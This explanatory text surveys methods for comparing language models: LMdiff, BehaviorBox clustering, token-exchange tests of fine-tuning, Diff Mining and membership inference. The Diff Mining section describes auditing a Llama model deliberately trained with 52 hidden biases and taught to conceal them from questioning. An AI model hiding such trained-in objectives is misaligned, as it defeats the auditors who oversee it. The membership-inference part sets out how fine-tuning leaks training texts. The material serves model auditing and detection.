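Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If it were 3 ranks in CommonsenseQA, the standard error would be 3 / √12,102, or about 0.03 ranks. The full corpus could then show a very small typical difference, even though the top 50 alone could not. Texts from the same document are not independent, so the calculation should treat them as a cluster.

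The selected texts can also suggest patterns that do not hold in other texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by finding the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, while the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and gave their dates.

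Annotators found patterns in 80% of the top-ten sentence lists for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets of ten sentences. They found patterns just as often when the researchers ranked sentences by a random direction in the model's internal space. On average, a neuron produced 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. The study concerned neurons, but users who rank texts by model difference could also mistake a pattern in the top texts for a general one. They can guard against this by mixing the top texts with random ones before looking for a pattern, and by repeating the search on a second corpus.

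Another safeguard is to run the same kind of comparison where there is no meaningful difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, comparing two samples from the same model. In LMdiff, comparing a model with itself would give only zeros, since the program does not sample responses. A more useful test would compare two models trained in the same way from different random starting points. If their top 50 texts look as striking as those of the pair under study, the list is weak evidence of anything specific to that pair.

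### Grouping the differences with BehaviorBox

LMdiff users have to work out for themselves what the top texts have in common. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates this step. It groups individual words in context, so it can find patterns across otherwise unrelated documents.

BehaviorBox calculates each word's probability under both models by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which gives one number per model even if the models split the word differently. A third model, Longformer, produces a contextual embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the word as used in that passage. BehaviorBox adds the two probabilities to this list and scales them up to make up 70% of its total magnitude, because otherwise the other 768 numbers would outweigh them.

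A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, next learns to describe each word's list $\mathbf{x}$ using a few of 3,000 features:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{f}\,\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the list into feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The second step reconstructs the list from these activations. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$, while allowing an average of at most 50 active features per word. Words that activate the same feature therefore tend to be similar in their use and in how well each model predicts them.

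For each feature, BehaviorBox takes up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the feature only if the median difference between the models on these words is above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability. A log-probability difference of 1 means that one model gives the word about 2.7 times the probability the other does. This second threshold keeps differences on rare words, whose probabilities are often too small to differ by 0.1.

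Finally, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a label for each group and checks it in a second pass. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected some labels by hand and discarded groups that made no sense.

They applied the method to about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. The models were Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, plus 7-billion versions with further training for use as assistants (Chat and DPO). The table gives each model's perplexity per word, where lower means better overall prediction, and examples of what each model predicted better:

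| Models compared | Perplexity | First model better at | Second model better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and 13B | 9.86 and 8.77 | Tabs in stories | Book formatting, vernacular speech |
| OLMo 7B and 13B | 9.80 and 8.76 | Notes about illustrations in HTML files | Separators in parish registers, phonetic spellings |
| Llama 7B and 7B-Chat | 9.86 and 13.91 | Library credits | "Were" after "if you", exclamation marks |
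| OLMo 7B and 7B-DPO | 9.80 and 12.76 | "Said" in fictional dialogue | "So much the", "have a word with" |
| Llama 7B and OLMo 7B | 9.86 and 9.80 | Tabs, opening quotation marks | HTML line breaks, spaces between sentences |

Llama and OLMo had almost the same perplexity, yet comparing models across the two families produced the most distinct features, so models with similar averages can still differ in many specific ways. The Chat model predicted the corpus much worse than its base model overall, but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

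That count ignores the size of the differences, which makes the Chat model look better than it is. The Chat model's median advantage was below 0.2 in probability for 12 of its 17 features, while the base model's was above 0.6 for eight of its nine. Some features are also near-duplicates. Four of the five features on which OLMo 7B beat the 13B model concern the same notes about illustrations and have identical median differences.

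The labels can be misleading too. Claude labeled one group of words, on which Llama 13B supposedly did better, as descriptions of landscapes. After Tjuatja and Neubig removed the words that did not fit this label, the two models predicted the remaining words almost equally well, with a median difference of only 0.003 in both probability and log-probability.

To see whether the differences also affect what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig generated 500 texts each with Llama 13B and OLMo 13B. They chose eight strings from the features, such as tabs, commas and "https", and predicted which model would use each more often. Six predictions held at the usual 5% significance level. A strict Bonferroni correction for eight tests would leave only the predictions for tabs, "https" and commas. The test supports some of the simplest features but did not cover the more complex ones, such as conditional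 "were".

Formatting is prominent in these results, as it was when Kempf and colleagues searched for tokens on which two Gemini models disagreed. Some of the formatting differences between Llama and OLMo may come from their tokenizers, since one could encode a run of tabs as one token and the other as several. Tjuatja and Neubig acknowledge that combining token probabilities into words may add noise when tokenizers differ.

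They also found that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start produced a partly different set of features, and they suggest combining the results of several runs. Features that recur are less likely to be accidents of training, but they can still reflect peculiarities of the corpus, because every run uses the same texts.

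## Finding and testing what fine-tuning changed

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the differences between the two should come from the additional training. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-2-ArXiv revealed damaged texts in BioLang. Strobelt and colleagues also examined three other pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Two of the results were surprising, and the third may have a cause unrelated to what fine-tuning did to the model.

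### Language names and Goethe's witches

One example compared GPT-2 with a fine-tuned version, GPT-2-ArXiv-NLP, on the abstract of a paper about language processing. As expected, the fine-tuned model usually assigned higher probabilities to terms from the field, such as "attention", "model" and "WMT BLEU" (a translation benchmark and a score for translations). But GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities to the names of languages and to "Transformer", the network design that both models use.

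Strobelt and colleagues do not determine the cause. The fine-tuned model may have been trained on text about many more languages and spread its probability among them. The language in the text could then become less likely even if language names as a group became more likely. If so, the detail view should show more languages among the fine-tuned model's top predictions at those positions, which is quick to check.

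The German pair contradicted the developers' expectations more directly. They expected GPT-2-German-Faust, fine-tuned on the two parts of Goethe's *Faust* (1808 and 1832), to handle other literature from a similar period better than its base model did. But the base model consistently did better on the excerpts they tried, which came from books written between 1200 and 1900. Their published example is from *Simplicius Simplicissimus*, a novel of 1668. They suggest that the fine-tuned model may have overfitted to the style of *Faust*, that the periods may differ too much, or that the old texts may be too close to modern German for the fine-tuning to help.

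Genre is another possible reason, since *Faust* is mostly verse and *Simplicissimus* is mostly prose. Comparing the models on Goethe's other verse plays, on prose from his lifetime and on modern prose would help separate these explanations. If the fine-tuned model does worse than the original model even on Goethe's other verse, overfitting to *Faust* becomes the most likely explanation.

The fine-tuned model predicted some words from the world of *Faust* better than the base model did, including "Hexe" (witch) and "Geister" (ghosts). The result for "Faust", which is the main character's name but also means "fist", depended on context. The base model predicted it better in a description of a fight, while the fine-tuned model predicted it better in a one-sentence summary of the play. An average over all occurrences of "Faust" could hide both effects.

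### Did DistilBERT forget how to predict words?

The remaining comparison used DistilBERT and DistilBERT-SST-2, the version fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. On the abstract of a scientific article, DistilBERT gave almost every token a much higher probability than DistilBERT-SST-2 did. Strobelt and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the model lost an earlier ability when it was trained on a new task.

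A simpler explanation is that a saved sentiment model may contain no word-prediction head. DistilBERT consists of a body, which turns text into lists of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into predictions. The original head predicts words, but fine-tuning for sentiment replaces it with one that chooses between "negative" and "positive".

The paper does not identify the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights), but the Strobelt and colleagues README names `distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english` as an example. Several pieces of evidence indicate that this checkpoint lacks the head:

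- A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from it gives the architecture as `DistilBertForSequenceClassification`, with "NEGATIVE" and "POSITIVE" as the only outputs.
- A loading log published by Clay (2023) shows that Transformers discards weights of the word-prediction head, such as `vocab_transform`, when it loads a DistilBERT model as a classifier.
- The weights on the page Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* take up 268 MB. The body and the sentiment head have 66,955,010 parameters, or 267.8 MB at four bytes each. Adding the word-prediction head's own weights would bring the file to about 270.3 MB.

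LMdiff loads every model as a word predictor. When weights are missing from a checkpoint, Transformers fills them with random values. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models* explains this for the opposite case, a word predictor loaded as a classifier. In DistilBERT, the missing weights include a 768-by-768 matrix that every word prediction passes through. Random values there would ruin the predictions even if fine-tuning had left the body untouched, so if the developers loaded this checkpoint, their comparison can't show forgetting.

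A fair test combines the fine-tuned body with the original head:

```python
from transformers import (AutoModelForMaskedLM, AutoTokenizer,
                          AutoModelForSequenceClassification)

base = "distilbert-base-uncased"
tuned = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english")
model = AutoModelForMaskedLM.from_pretrained(base)
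model.distilbert.load_state_dict(tuned.distilbert.state_dict())

model.save_pretrained("sst2-original-head")
AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(base).save_pretrained("sst2-original-head")
```

LMdiff can then compare the folder `sst2-original-head` with DistilBERT. If the two models predict about equally well, the random head caused the original difference. If the combined model is still much worse, fine-tuning has changed the body so much that the old head no longer works with it. That would be better evidence of forgetting, although a newly trained head might still recover the ability.

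### Turning an observation into a test

Strobelt and colleagues present LMdiff as a source of hypotheses. They stress that it cannot prove them or show which model is generally better at a task, and that this requires statistical analysis. Their observation about language names comes from a single abstract, but it is specific enough to test:

1. Collect 200 abstracts on language processing, published after the fine-tuning so that neither model has seen them. Leave out the abstract that suggested the idea.
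2. Before looking at any results, write down a list of language names and a list of control words, such as countries and companies that appear about as often in these papers.
3. Run both models over the abstracts with LMdiff's preprocessing command, and take the token probabilities from the caches.
4. Calculate one number for each abstract, using only the first occurrence of each word, because later ones are easier to predict from the text before them.

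For an abstract $a$ with language names $L_a$ and control words $C_a$, this number is:

$$d_a = \frac{1}{|L_a|}\sum_{w \in L_a} \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)} \; - \; \frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{w \in C_a} \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

The first average measures how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of language names, and the second does the same for the control words. Without the controls, a drop might only mean that the fine-tuned model predicts all names worse. Using one number per abstract prevents a paper that mentions twelve languages from counting as twelve independent observations.

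As an invented example, suppose the 200 values have a mean of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 / √200, or about 0.106, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.51 to −0.09. This interval excludes zero, so the data would support the hypothesis. The mean of −0.30 would indicate that fine-tuning multiplied the probability of language names by about 0.74 relative to the control words. With only 50 abstracts, the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval from −0.72 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the data would not settle the question.

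This result would show the drop but not its cause. Testing whether the fine-tuned model spreads its probability over more languages requires running the models again and adding up the probabilities of all language names at each position.

### Which changes affect the answers?

Fine-tuning can change a model without affecting how well it does the task it is used for. The Qwen Pilot Team tested this in *Sparse but Critical* by exchanging tokens between the base model Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes successful attempts more likely.

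The team first had the fine-tuned models solve problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compared each one's predictions with its base model's at every position of the solutions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with the method DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, whose training restricts changes more tightly. Many of these positions held numerals and operators that the base model already predicted confidently.

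A version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, differed from the base model at many more positions. The size of this contrast is somewhat uncertain because the team measured each model on its own solutions rather than on the same text.

In the exchange experiments, one model wrote the solution, but the other model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results for 2024. The counts exclude exchanges that did not change the token.

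| Model writing the solution | Source of exchanged tokens | Exchanges per solution | Accuracy without exchanges | Accuracy with exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

The gains in accuracy are much more convincing than the drops, which alone would be weak evidence because almost any interference can spoil a solution. Random interference would not more than double the base model's accuracy. On the 2025 problems, an average of 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised that accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. The fine-tuned model helped find the right positions and supplied the tokens, so the experiment does not show that the base model could have made these choices alone.

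These decisive changes would be easy to miss in LMdiff. At high-divergence positions, the fine-tuned model's first choice was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. When such a token appears in the text, its rank differs by at most two between the models. A search for the largest rank differences would list such a text far below one with a single badly predicted rare word.

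Fine-tuning that changes a model more does not necessarily improve it more. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. As the training set grew, the KL divergence from the base model first fell and then rose sharply, especially when the examples contained facts the base model rarely got right. Ye and colleagues then reset the most-changed parameters to their values before fine-tuning. Depending on the training data, they could undo up to 90% of the parameter changes without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10%.

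### Searching for words that are not in the text

If fine-tuning on recipes made "cake" more likely everywhere, LMdiff's colours and BehaviorBox's groups could show this only where "cake" appears in the text.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead search the whole vocabulary. With their recommended settings, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, the method subtracts the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token $v$ made this selection:

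$$s(v) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\,v \text{ is among the 100 largest values of } \ell^{\text{tuned}}_v(x) - \ell^{\text{base}}_v(x)\,\right]$$

The sum runs over all positions, with $x$ as the text up to that point, and the method returns the 100 tokens with the highest counts. Because it uses logits, it can detect changes in very improbable words. If the other logits stay the same, raising a rare token's logit by 2.3 makes it about ten times as likely, even if its probability only rises from one in a million to one in 100,000.

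Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models whose training was known, including a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. The method found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on the models' internal activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as cake text. An AI agent that received these tokens also identified the subject of the training more accurately. The top tokens for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

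A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 injected biases. Its developers had trained it to believe, for example, that the systems scoring AI answers prefer recipes with chocolate, and then to hide these beliefs. On ordinary web text, "chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another bias, at 14.9%. Overall, the most boosted tokens included ones related to at least a third of the biases.

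The results still depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

Finding a token such as "chocolate" is also easier than identifying the bias behind it. Kocher and colleagues could compare their tokens with a list of the biases, but an auditor without that list would have to guess what "chocolate" or "aluminum" meant and then question the model about it. The list of tokens for web text also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "with". A useful control would be to compare the same tokens with 52 biases the model did not have and count the apparent matches. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and relied on language models as judges, whose ratings vary. Like LMdiff, the method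 requires a shared tokenizer.

A single list can also mix several subjects, so Kocher and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens that are boosted in the same contexts. For a model trained on both cakes and Python comments, the method produced separate groups for baking and code, although "Cake" also appeared in the code group. Another group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

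### Looking for memorised training text

Strobelt and colleagues suggest that a future version of LMdiff could search for training examples and personal information that a model has memorised. Membership inference is the related task of deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. A high probability alone is poor evidence that it was, since some texts are easy for any model to predict. Comparing the fine-tuned model's probability with the base model's helps correct for this.

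Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, make this comparison only at the set of positions $E$ where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. With $\delta_t$ as the fine-tuned model's log-probability for the actual token minus the base model's, their score is:

$$\mathrm{EZ} = \frac{\sum_{t \in E} \max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t \in E} \max(-\delta_t, 0)}$$

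For differences of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 1.6 / 0.2 = 8. A high score means fine-tuning mostly raised the probabilities of the actual tokens, but not enough to make them the top prediction.

Wrong predictions are informative because each training step raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The increase is therefore 19 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.05 as for one with a probability of 0.95. In a test with GPT-2 and Wikipedia articles, fine-tuning improved the actual token's rank at 69% of the wrongly predicted positions in training texts, compared with 52% in other texts. At correctly predicted positions, it improved the rank 32% of the time in training texts and 28% in other texts.

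LMdiff's caches already contain the necessary data for autoregressive models. The fine-tuned model's prediction is wrong when the token's rank under that model is greater than 1, and $\delta_t$ can be calculated from the two probabilities.

Detection depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. The table shows the share of training texts that the method identified in a collection of news articles, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of other texts. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

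| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings could leak more or less. The method was also more likely to wrongly flag short texts as training data. In a separate test with GPT-2-XL, the wrongly flagged texts averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all texts outside the training data.

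Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when few of the texts were in the training data. On the Wikipedia articles, the method found 66.3% of GPT-2's training texts at that rate. If a user checked 10,000 such texts and 100 of them were training texts, the method would correctly flag about 66 and wrongly flag about 99. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 14% of the training texts, so it would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 10.
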